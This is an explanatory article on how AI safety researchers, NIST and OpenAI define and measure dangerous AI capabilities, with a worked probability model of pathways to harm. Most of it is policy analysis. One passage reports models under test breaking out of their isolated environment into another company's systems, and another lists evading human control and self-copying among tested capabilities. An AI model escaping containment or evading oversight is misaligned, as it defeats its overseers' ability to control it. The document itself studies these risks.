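# What makes an AI capability dangerous: the definitions and how they apply

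## What the definition says and where it came from

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that makes serious harm easier to cause. The usual examples are breaking into computer systems, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and manipulating people. Companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier models, test for these capabilities before release. Several have also set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which they must strengthen their safeguards. Legislators have begun to write their own thresholds.

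Drawing any such line is hard because almost every useful ability has a harmful use. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the subject, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed that AI is dual-use in the same way human intelligence is. For example, both attackers and defenders can use software that searches code for weaknesses. If a harmful use were enough to make an ability dangerous, nearly everything a good model can do would count as dangerous, and nobody could use the label to decide which models need guarding.

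In August 2026, Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a narrower test in the second part of CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. He calls a capability dangerous if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", and significantly dangerous if, as a result, more kinds of people can cause the harm, or the harm becomes substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. This is one author's wording in an introductory article, not an established standard, but it is a good place to begin because a reader can check each term against a real case.

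### The terms

A pathway to harm is the chain of steps by which a given actor could cause a specified harmful outcome. The actor may be a novice, an expert, an organisation, a state or the AI system itself. Spear phishing is an example that Brundage and colleagues discuss at length. The attacker poses as a friend or colleague and sends one person a tailored message to try to extract money or secrets. To do this well, the attacker has to pick a victim worth the effort, research that person's social and professional circle, and write something the victim will believe.

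A constraint is anything that stops or slows an actor on the pathway, such as a lack of expertise, materials, time, money, staff or secrecy. The bottleneck is the constraint that most limits success. The bottleneck in the most advanced spear phishing is probably skilled labour, because the attacker has to research each victim and write to them carefully. An attacker who does not speak the victim's language faces a further constraint.

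Musheno does not define "credible". The closest thing to a working test is in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). (A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks.) NIST advises developers to write down, before they train a model, who might misuse it, what chain of tasks leads to the harm, how the model affects each task, and what harm would follow, drawing on real data, case studies or expert opinion. NIST calls the result a threat profile, though much of the field calls it a threat model. If nobody can provide these details for a pathway without guessing, it probably shouldn't count as "credible".

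"Materially" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret, and Musheno puts no number on it. It could mean that the model noticeably eases some constraint or, more strictly, that easing the constraint noticeably improves the actor's chance of causing the harm. The two readings give different answers when the constraint is not the bottleneck. A model that writes excellent propaganda saves a propagandist a lot of work, but a propagandist without an audience is hardly closer to swaying an election. Musheno's own examples make sense only on the stricter reading. One is much like the propaganda case, and the other is a model that explains uranium enrichment but supplies no centrifuges.

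Uplift also implies a comparison. It is the improvement a model causes over a baseline, which is what the actor could do without the model, using the tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, can produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information is on the public internet. The paper therefore focuses on marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces over the baseline. It reviews seven published analyses of how people might misuse open models and finds six of them incomplete by this measure. It adds that these six are not wrong, but are insufficient by themselves to show that the risk has increased. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current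 evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

An evaluation's result depends a good deal on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including web search and closed models that a company serves from its own computers. NIST counts existing AI models among the tools an attacker already has. This is realistic, but if a developer compares each new model only with the last one, every release can look immaterial even though the releases together help a novice a great deal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that users can train an open model further and strip out its protections, so a comparison on release day is not conclusive for such a model.

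The second half of the definition lists changes in who can cause the harm and in its speed, scale, reliability and concealment. Brundage and colleagues forecast much the same changes in 2018. They expected AI to let more actors carry out attacks, at a higher rate and against a wider range of plausible targets, and to make attacks more effective and harder to trace. Spear phishing shows most of these changes. When software does the research and writing, people without the skill or the language can try it. One attacker can also send tailored messages to many victims, which eases the trade-off between reaching many people and fooling them. Any crime becomes easier to conceal when a machine takes over a task that would have put the criminal in view.

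Any one of the five effects is enough, so a model that doesn't help newcomers attack but makes experienced experts much faster still qualifies as significantly dangerous. One effect described in 2018 doesn't clearly fit among the five. Brundage and colleagues thought that distance from the victim, together with the expectation of never being caught, could make people more willing to attack. Concealment covers part of this effect, but the rest is a change in motive, which Musheno's wording doesn't cover because it is about means.

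"Significantly" is also easy to misread as describing the size of the harm. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in open image models because people were using them to make sexual images of real individuals without consent. Once someone has adapted a model to do this, non-experts find it far easier to use than Photoshop. More people can then do the harm, so the capability is significantly dangerous on Musheno's wording. The harm to victims is real, but it is far below the severe harm that developers' frameworks mostly address. Severe harm means harm above a stated size, which OpenAI's 2025 framework sets at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to state the size of the harm separately.

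### Ladders and gates

Musheno explains the idea with the image of a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. The outcome might be the compromise of a critical computer system, the release of a lethal pathogen or the completion of a nuclear weapon. The ladder represents the resources and expertise the actor uses to reach the gate. Its rungs include money, materials, staff, infrastructure, legal authority and channels of distribution as well as knowledge.

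Few actors start with nothing. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has much of what it needs to cause harm, while a novice has very little. AI can fill in missing steps by supplying information, writing code, translating, planning, diagnosing failures, or working faster than people do. What the model adds may therefore be the last step one actor needs and nearly worthless to another. Musheno holds that the steps still missing matter as much as the AI capabilities themselves.

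He warns that the height of a gate measures how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome is. The two are easy to confuse with nuclear weapons, which are both very hard to build and very destructive. But a hospital that runs outdated software may be an easy target, and an attack on it can still kill people.

Musheno describes a gate's height as the difficulty for the specified actor, but the ladder already represents what that actor has, so a careless reader could count the actor's resources twice. It is cleaner to let the outcome set the height and vary only the ladder. The analogy is also imperfect because rungs on a real ladder are interchangeable, while most constraints on a pathway are not. For example, good advice about building a nuclear bomb can't replace fissile material.

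Musheno notes that in some domains an autonomous system, rather than a person, can climb most or all of the ladder by itself. He mainly has in mind the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Six things to report

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, usually measure whether a model can complete a task. Musheno wants evaluators to report how that performance changes a pathway, and he lists six things they should state:

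1. the harmful outcome in question, and the point at which it becomes feasible;
2. the actor, and what that actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that the model weakens or removes;
4. what changes as a result, whether in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise an actor needs;
5. the human help and the physical barriers that are still in the way;
6. whether the same capability could also help defenders.

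Nothing in the definition corresponds to the sixth item. A capability can weaken a constraint on attackers, and so count as dangerous, even if it helps defenders more. Automated discovery of software flaws may turn out to be an example, since defenders can use it to find and fix the flaws first.

Two years earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had drawn up a six-step scheme that overlaps considerably with Musheno's list. Its steps cover, in order, the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defending against any new risk, and the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis. They say more about defence than Musheno does and less about the actor. He deals with uncertainty outside his list, by asking evaluators to disclose the limits of their results. Results are limited because a model's performance varies with the prompt, the tools, the time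 allowed and the user's skill, and because safe tests cannot fully reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis.

### The definitions of 2023

Earlier, researchers mostly defined dangerous capabilities by what they might lead to. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. They defined extreme harm as damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable upheaval such as a war between states. The first part of the CSIS series defines misalignment as behaviour that diverges from what a system's developers or users intended.

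Shevlane and colleagues also listed nine capabilities to look for. Seven are cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition, deception, political strategy, long-range planning and the ability to build new AI systems. The other two are a model's awareness of whether someone is testing it and its ability to copy itself and keep itself running elsewhere.

Their rule of thumb depends on whether a model's abilities are "sufficient" for a catastrophe. They concede that a user can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks, or get it from hired workers or another AI system. Whether the model's abilities suffice therefore depends on who is using it, which the rule doesn't specify.

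In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the same idea to define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. They gave four examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough to qualify: allowing a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons; producing highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation; unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities; and evading human control. The first example does specify an actor, the non-expert. They admitted that it was unclear where the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" should be, and that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use.

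Anderljung and colleagues cite a case in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They took this as a sign that weapons-related capabilities were starting to emerge. Under Musheno's newer definition, we would also need to know who would use the list, whether that person could have found an equally deadly compound in a library, and whether a shortage of candidate poisons ever held poisoners back, or whether the difficulty was in making and delivering one. These questions concern the actor, the baseline and the constraint, which the 2023 definitions don't specify.

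The NIST draft of January 2025 had already combined the actor, the chain of tasks, the comparison with existing tools and the barriers that remain, and Musheno says his approach resembles it. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST announced that the draft underscores a marginal-risk framework. Musheno's contribution was mainly to condense these elements into one sentence for the test and a second for the higher grade.

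The older rule still has one advantage. People can apply it without guessing who will use the model or how, so it is the more cautious choice when the pathways to harm are unknown. Shevlane and colleagues warned that evaluators will struggle to anticipate every plausible pathway, especially with highly capable models that might find creative ones. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not cover risks nobody has yet understood. A definition that requires a credible pathway has the same limitation, because it does not count an ability as dangerous if nobody has thought of its harmful use.

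### Capability, propensity and risk

Shevlane and colleagues divide evaluations into those that test a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and those that test its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. A model can be capable of harm without tending to misbehave, or the reverse. For example, a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous even though it is perfectly aligned with its user, while a model that ignores its instructions may be too weak to hurt anybody. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers propensity much harder to test than capability, because the tester has to establish whether a model actually will misbehave given the opportunity.

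Refusing is a matter of propensity. A model that declines to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help, and NIST counts a model as dual-use even when it ships with safeguards against its unsafe capabilities. A practical reason for this is that a model trained to decline a harmful request will often comply once an adversary rewords it. Shevlane and colleagues assume misuse from the outset, so they don't credit a model with good behaviour that a determined user could get around.

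A model's capabilities are also hard to determine. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A test result is therefore much stronger evidence of the minimum a model can do than of what it cannot do.

NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability that a harm occurs and its magnitude, and stresses that misuse risk is "not a function of the model alone". It also depends on how many people want to cause the harm, what resources they have, how physical materials are controlled, and how well society can defend itself. Two countries could therefore face quite different risks from the same model, and patching a widely used program can lower the risk without changing the model's capability.

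Other industries set limits on risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model with comparable confidence. Koessler et al. recommend that, for now, companies decide how much risk they would accept, map the pathways to harm to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions.

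## Why a high test score is not enough: a worked example

A capability threshold helps manage risk only if the ability it measures affects the harm. Whether it does depends on the rest of the pathway, as the simple arithmetic model below illustrates. The model is this reference's own, and its invented numbers do not describe any real weapon, attack or AI system.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average yearly harm over many years under the same conditions. For one type of actor, it is the product of four terms:

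- N, the number of actors of that type who might attempt the harm;
- r, the number of attempts each of them makes per year;
- P, the chance that an attempt succeeds;
- S, the harm that each success causes.

Adding up the results for every type of actor gives the total:

Expected harm per year = sum over actor types of (N × r × P × S)

P is itself a product. Suppose that a pathway has five steps, and that the actor has to complete all of them before anyone notices. Then:

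P = chance of escaping detection × p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

If we ignore detection for now and assume the chances of completing the five steps are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, their product, P, is 0.018, so fewer than two attempts in a hundred succeed.

Now suppose an AI model makes step 1 certain. P rises only to 0.020, because the actor could nearly always do step 1 anyway. If the model instead raises the chance at step 3, the bottleneck, from 0.1 to 0.5, P rises to 0.090, five times as high as before. But if step 3 requires a material that the actor cannot get, its chance is zero, and P stays at zero however much the model helps with everything else.

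A test score can hide all this. Suppose evaluators test actors on each of the five steps separately, with the model's help, and publish the average result.

| What the model does | Average over the five steps | P |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 56% | 0.018 |
| Makes step 1 certain | 58% | 0.020 |
| Raises step 3 from 0.1 to 0.5 | 64% | 0.090 |
| Makes every step except step 3 certain | 82% | 0.100 |
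| Makes every step except step 3 certain, but the actor cannot get the material for step 3 | 80% | 0 |

The actor has almost the same chance of success with a model that brings the average to 82% as with one that brings it to 64%, although the first looks far more alarming. Even with an average of 80%, the actor can have no chance of success. The average can also understate the danger. In this example, a rise from 56% to 64% means five times as many successful attacks.

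A product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor. If one step has a 0.1 chance of success, P is at most 0.1, even if the actor does everything else perfectly.

The sum over actor types also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 novices with the step chances above and 20 experts whose P is already 0.3. Each makes an attempt once every fifty years on average, and each success injures 100 people. The novices then cause 36 injuries a year and the experts 12. If a model raises step 3 to 0.5 for the novices, they cause 180 injuries a year, and the total rises from 48 to 192. The experts were already good at step 3, so the model doesn't help them. Evaluators who tested it only on experts would find no uplift and miss the fourfold increase in harm.

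### How the five changes enter the formula

Each of the five changes in Musheno's definition moves a different part of the formula, and most of them can move more than one.

| Change | Term it moves most directly | Terms it may also move |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cause the harm | P, for a group that previously had almost no chance | N and r, if people in that group realise they could succeed |
| Speed | r, if the actor attacks repeatedly | The chance of escaping detection; S, if defenders have less time to limit the damage |
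| Scale | S | r, if one actor can run many attacks at once |
| Reliability | The step chances in P | r, if success encourages further attempts |
| Concealment | The chance of escaping detection | r, because an actor still at large can try again |

Speed fits least well. An extortionist who can finish a job in a day instead of a month may attack thirty times as often, which r captures. But if someone intends to attack only once, quicker preparation does not increase the number of attacks. The harm arrives sooner, which may matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent it, though the yearly total may hardly change.

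P is also multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If only half of all attempts escape detection, P in the example falls from 0.018 to 0.009. A model that raised the chance of escape from 0.5 to 0.9 would nearly double P without making the actor any better at the five steps. A test of technical skill alone would not measure this effect.

The formula can also account for motive, which Musheno's wording leaves out. NIST's misuse guidelines list "motivational barriers" among the things that hold back chemical and biological attacks. People may never have thought of such an attack, may believe it is too difficult, or may fear that investigators will trace it to them. NIST observes that a model's help could make a complex process seem more manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. More people might then try, which would raise N or r even if the help was too poor to raise P.

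### Where the model breaks down

The calculation treats the five steps as independent. They usually aren't, because someone who is good at one technical task is likely to be good at the next. Suppose that one actor in ten has proper training, that trained actors always complete steps 2 and 3, and that untrained actors never complete step 3. The overall chances of completing steps 2 and 3 can still be 0.5 and 0.1, but the chance of completing both is now 0.1 rather than 0.05, which doubles P to 0.036.

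Dependence between steps can also make a model's help look bigger than it is. Suppose actors who could already complete step 3 have a 0.8 chance of completing step 4, while the weaker actors who complete step 3 only with the model's help have a 0.3 chance. Of every 100 actors who reach step 3, 50 now complete it instead of 10, but only 20 of those 50 complete step 4. P is then 0.045, so the model has made success two and a half times as likely, rather than five times.

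In principle, the multiplication can be made exact if each number is the chance of completing a step given that the same actor has completed all the earlier ones. A test that starts every participant afresh at each step doesn't measure that chance. To measure it, evaluators would have to follow people through the whole pathway or a harmless imitation of it.

An actor may also be able to retry a step. Seven attempts at step 3, with a chance of 0.1 each time, give about a 52% chance of at least one success, which is roughly the chance of succeeding in a single try with the model's help. For a patient actor, the model may therefore mainly save time, by cutting the average number of tries needed from ten to two. These figures assume that failure is a matter of luck. Someone who doesn't understand what went wrong may fail the seventh time for the same reason as the first, and each failure may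 use up scarce material or attract attention. Retries tend to be easier on a computer than in a laboratory, and evaluators of simulated network attacks can run the same model many times and count how often it succeeds.

If actors already have another pathway with a P of 0.05, raising the first pathway's P from 0.018 to 0.020 makes no difference to them. Raising it to 0.090 does help, but it improves their best option by a factor of 1.8, not five. NIST likewise notes that some actors already have a high chance of success through certain pathways, so access to a model adds less.

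The zero in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because a missing material blocks the pathway as drawn but an actor may find another route. NIST accepts that models cannot directly supply physical infrastructure, but adds that they may help actors work out the minimum they need, find other methods or materials, or look for ways past existing controls. An evaluator who wants to rely on a physical barrier therefore has to check whether it blocks every practical route.

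The step estimates are also uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. An evaluator who estimates each of the five chances at twice its true value will overestimate P by a factor of 32. For chemical and biological attacks, NIST acknowledges that precise figures may be hard to produce and that there is little historical data for estimating even the baseline. It advises developers to consider leaving a margin of safety, and a larger one where the risk is more severe or less certain. The formula is much more useful for deciding which step to test carefully than for predicting how many people will be hurt.

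Somebody still has to decide how large a change must be to count as "material", and whether to measure it as a ratio or a difference. A fivefold rise from one in a billion to five in a billion may not be worth anyone's attention. A rise of only 11%, like the one from the improvement to step 1, could be very serious if the expected harm was already 10,000 deaths a year.

RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), a comment by a US research institute on the first draft of NIST's guidelines, suggested that developers need more specific recommendations on risk thresholds. The second draft still advises each developer to consider the risk in light of its own risk tolerance, which may reflect its legal obligations. So two developers could agree on every number in the formula but still disagree about whether the capability is dangerous.

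### Why NIST distrusts simple readings of test results

NIST's January 2025 draft takes a similar position without a formula. It notes that an actor must often complete a chain of tasks to harm the public, and that a model may help with only some of them. The rest may require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution or complicated work in the physical world. NIST adds that malicious actors may already have tools that suit them better than a foundation model, and that existing protections, such as controls on dangerous materials, may have a far greater effect on the real risk.

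In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST describes three ways access to a model could create marginal risk: by expanding the pool of actors, improving their success rates, or increasing the potential impact. These correspond closely to N, P and S. NIST also warns that the impact may be limited if actors overcome technical barriers but not operational ones, such as the need for facilities and equipment. In the formula, this means a high chance of success at most steps and a very low chance at one.

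NIST's other main concern is that performance on one task may be poor evidence of performance on another, even when the two seem related. It cautions that a cheap early benchmark may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests then fail to confirm. NIST does not estimate how often this happens.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. NIST points out that evaluators may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist expertise that a real attacker has. They also cannot ethically test many attacks by carrying them out. NIST therefore recommends that evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of the model, for example by adjusting the prompts or training it further, and allow for any remaining gap between their resources and an attacker's.

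NIST suggests using cheap tests mainly to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and moving on to more expensive tests if the results are unclear or worrying. This makes sense when the cheap test is much easier than the real task. A model that can't answer basic questions about a subject is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through advanced work in it, but answering them correctly doesn't show that a model can.

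Good models soon pass the easy tests. In January 2025, NIST warned that tests simpler than the misuse itself were often of limited use for chemical and biological risks, because the best models often matched human experts on them. Once a model does well on such a test, the result can't rule out a dangerous capability, so evaluators need a test closer to the harmful task.

NIST sorts tests by how closely they match the harmful task. The closest match is the task itself, done where it is safe and permitted, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system. The next closest is a safe proxy that requires the same abilities, such as making a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one. Evaluators can also test a single difficult step. If the model does badly on that step, it very likely can't do the whole task, but doing well doesn't show that it can do the other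 steps. Evidence from a distantly related task is good enough only where a large error is acceptable.

Testing a model by itself can mislead evaluators even when they choose the right step to test. An actor who can already do step 3 doesn't need the model to do it, so the result that matters is how well the two perform together. NIST notes that many tasks can't be simply divided between the person and the AI, and that testing the pair is then the only way to get a directly meaningful result. Uplift studies, such as a laboratory trial with novices, do this by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

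NIST wants such studies to include enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and to measure speed and confidence as well as success. It also suggests paying particular attention to the best performers, because they may pose a significant risk even when the average improvement is small. This follows from the sum over actor types. If a model turns one novice in fifty into a capable attacker and does nothing for the others, the average hardly changes, but 1,000 novices would now include 20 capable attackers.

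Comparing two models' scores can also be informative. Suppose that laboratory studies have already measured how much one model helps people, and a second model does much worse than the first on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. NIST would allow a developer to conclude that the second model's risk is manageable. The benchmark score is useful here because the earlier studies link it to what people can achieve with a model's help.

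Someone could use NIST's caution as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome result, since no safe test fully reproduces a real attack. The draft partly guards against this by asking developers to explain how each test relates to the misuse in question, and to compare their measurements with what happens once similar models are in use. But the guidelines are voluntary, so developers don't have to provide that explanation.

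### The draft's status in late 2026

NIST appears never to have finalized its January 2025 draft of the misuse guidelines. It had revised an earlier version in response to more than 70 experts, and it took comments on the new draft until 15 March 2025. NIST still called it a draft in August 2025, when it planned a set of security controls for AI systems, Executive Gov reported. NIST's list of AI news in mid-November 2026 included later documents from the same series, on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release, but no final version of the guidelines.

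The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, has since changed its name twice. According to NIST, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By November 2026, NIST was calling it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its tasks still include developing guidelines and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

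The center has kept some of the draft's caution about benchmarks in its later work. In January 2026 it sought comments on a guide to automated tests of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", though they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. People can fairly cite the 2025 draft for its reasoning, but it is not a settled US standard, and developers are not required to follow it.

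### What a mathematics score would need

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on its original 50 problems was about 5%. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in September 2026.

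This is a large improvement in capability, but it does not by itself show that any constraint on a harm has weakened. The result isn't tied to a particular actor or harmful outcome, so we can't place it on a pathway. The 97.6% is neither the value of P in the formula nor the chance of completing any of the steps. Some harmful projects may involve mathematics, but better mathematical ability would do little for a project held up by a lack of materials, money or access.

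A model that solves very hard mathematics problems may also be better at other tasks that require long and careful reasoning, and some of those may be dangerous. Under NIST's scheme, however, the mathematics score is evidence from a distantly related task. It can justify running a more direct test but can't replace one.

Codebreaking is an obvious place to start, because modern encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Evaluators would first have to establish that the mathematics is what limits attackers. If attackers usually get in with stolen passwords or through outdated software, they don't need to break the encryption, and a brilliant mathematician would barely improve their chances. But if an attacker has already collected encrypted messages and has no other way to read them, their chance of success at the decryption step is close to zero because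 they lack a method. A model that found one could raise P enormously.

Researchers would next need to test the model on the task itself or a safe proxy for it. For example, they could ask it to attack a weakened version of an encryption system and have independent cryptographers check whether it got further than the best published methods. They would also need to compare its results with those of specialists using existing software and earlier AI models, since a result those specialists could easily match would show little uplift. They would then have to repeat the test to see whether the model succeeded reliably.

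Even after a confirmed break, an attacker still has to obtain the encrypted data, and defenders may be able to switch to another system before many attackers can use the method. A method that required a national intelligence agency's computers would help only a few states, while one that worked on rented machines could let ordinary criminals obtain the same secrets.

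## OpenAI's five tests and two danger levels

Tracing how one capability could lead to a harm takes so much work that a developer has to choose which capabilities to examine this closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is the company's policy for making that choice and acting on the results. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. For each area, it writes a threat model and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

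OpenAI uses the five tests to decide which areas to track. It then uses the two levels to classify individual models within those areas, so a model itself never passes or fails the five tests.

### The five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these five criteria partly on a similar framework from Meta.

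A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm. OpenAI's test is close to Musheno's "credible pathway", and it also leaves open how much evidence a pathway needs. On a generous reading, a pathway that someone has only sketched out would pass, as would one whose steps experts have checked.

"Severe" refers to the size of the harm at the end of the pathway. OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars is lower than the one Shevlane and colleagues set for extreme harm, at least in lives, but it is still high, as OpenAI acknowledges. A cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals and killed fifty patients would fall far short of it. OpenAI wants the worst risks to receive attention in proportion to their size, and it relies on its other safety measures for many smaller harms. This is reasonable if those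 measures are good, but the framework sets no thresholds for them.

OpenAI also doesn't state whether the figures apply to one event or to the total across many. This matters for cybercrime, where each theft may cost a few million dollars but a tool that multiplied the number of thefts could push the total into the hundreds of billions. OpenAI justifies its High threshold for cybersecurity partly by the danger of scaling up the volume of existing attacks, which suggests it counts the total.

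A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for the harm. Unlike the other criteria, this one depends on what evaluators know how to do. A capability can be dangerous even if nobody can test for it, and the dangers people understand least are probably the hardest to measure. The criterion is still defensible in practice, because a promise to act at a threshold is worth little if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI also keeps a separate research list for some capabilities that don't qualify, so how much real danger the criterion excludes depends on what the company does about that list.

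A risk is net new only if existing tools and resources, such as those available in 2021, could not bring about the outcome "as described" without frontier AI. OpenAI specifies that the description includes the scale, the threat actor and the cost. A government laboratory may have been able to make a certain poison for decades, but if a lone amateur couldn't, the amateur's attack is a net new outcome. So is a fraud that criminals could once commit against dozens of people and can now commit against millions.

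"Net new" therefore covers most of what Musheno means by "significantly". OpenAI lists the actor and the scale explicitly. Cost covers speed and reliability indirectly, since an attacker who works faster or fails less often usually pays less for each success. OpenAI doesn't mention concealment here, though an evaluator could include it in the description of the outcome.

However, people can make almost anything net new by describing it narrowly enough, for example as a ransom attack that costs $900 instead of $1,000. If they describe the outcome broadly, as "a hospital pays a ransom", no model could add anything new, because criminals already extort hospitals. OpenAI doesn't specify how large a difference in scale or cost has to be, so this test is as vague as Musheno's "materially". It also works poorly for gradual improvement. If a model raises attackers' chance of success from 2% to 10%,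 five times as many attacks succeed, but nothing becomes possible that was impossible before, so the change is net new only if the description includes how often attacks succeed.

Finally, the severe harm has to be immediate once the outcome occurs, or inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. This is probably because people can notice slow, reversible harms and respond to them, so a company has less need to prepare for them. But slow harms can be very large. Suppose a model helped fraudsters drain hundreds of billions of dollars from pension funds over ten years. Banks and police could respond along the way, so the risk might fail this test even if in practice they responded too late. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same revision, saying its risks don't fit the criteria.

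### High and Critical

A model reaches High when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", where a vector is a route to the harm. It reaches Critical when they present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement accompanying the policy, says that High capability could amplify existing pathways and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

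For biological and chemical threats, a model is High if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the technical work on a regulated or new biological threat without human help once people connect it to the right equipment.

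OpenAI tracks only net new risks, but it can still define High by existing routes to harm because one of these routes can lead to a new outcome. At High, the weapon or method may be familiar, but more people can use it, or it can be used on a larger scale. At Critical, the weapon or method has no ready precedent.

OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model and safeguards against the relevant harm before it releases one. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what those development safeguards should be, and it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had. An earlier version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because it did not use them in its work.

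To classify a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an expert's attempt to misuse the model. The committee then makes an overall judgement, so a high score doesn't automatically mean the model has reached the threshold.

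OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the whole point of such tests is to establish an upper bound. It suggests a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much better the model might do with improved prompting and tools. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account but doesn't give a margin.

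The same review points out that the biological threshold doesn't specify what share of novices the model has to help, which could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. This is a serious gap because even 0.01% of a million people with access to a model would be a hundred people, though very few of them would want to build a weapon.

### Why the levels do not match Musheno's

A few examples show that High and Critical don't correspond to "dangerous" and "significantly dangerous", even though each pair has a lower and an upper grade.

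| What the model does | Musheno's wording | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a skilled attacker a modest but real advantage at the bottleneck | Dangerous | Below High |
| Lets non-experts make sexual images of real people without their consent | Significantly dangerous | Outside the framework, because the harm is below the severity bar |
| Enables novices to create a known biological threat | Significantly dangerous | High |
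| Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat | Significantly dangerous | Critical |

High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, corresponds to Musheno's upper grade, because OpenAI's thresholds for High involve either more people who can cause the harm or harm on a larger scale. OpenAI has no name for a capability that is merely "dangerous". Critical depends on whether the route to harm is new, which Musheno's grades don't cover.

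The schemes also treat the size of the harm differently. Musheno has evaluators state it separately, whereas OpenAI's scheme covers only severe harm. A capability can therefore be significantly dangerous under Musheno's scheme without coming close to OpenAI's High level. The reverse seems less likely, because a model that significantly increases a risk of severe harm has almost certainly changed who can cause that harm, or how quickly, widely, reliably or secretly they can cause it.

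OpenAI's levels are less useful as a general description of danger, but they specify what a company should do. Someone who has established that a capability is significantly dangerous under Musheno's definition still has to decide whether to release the model.

### The 2021 baseline

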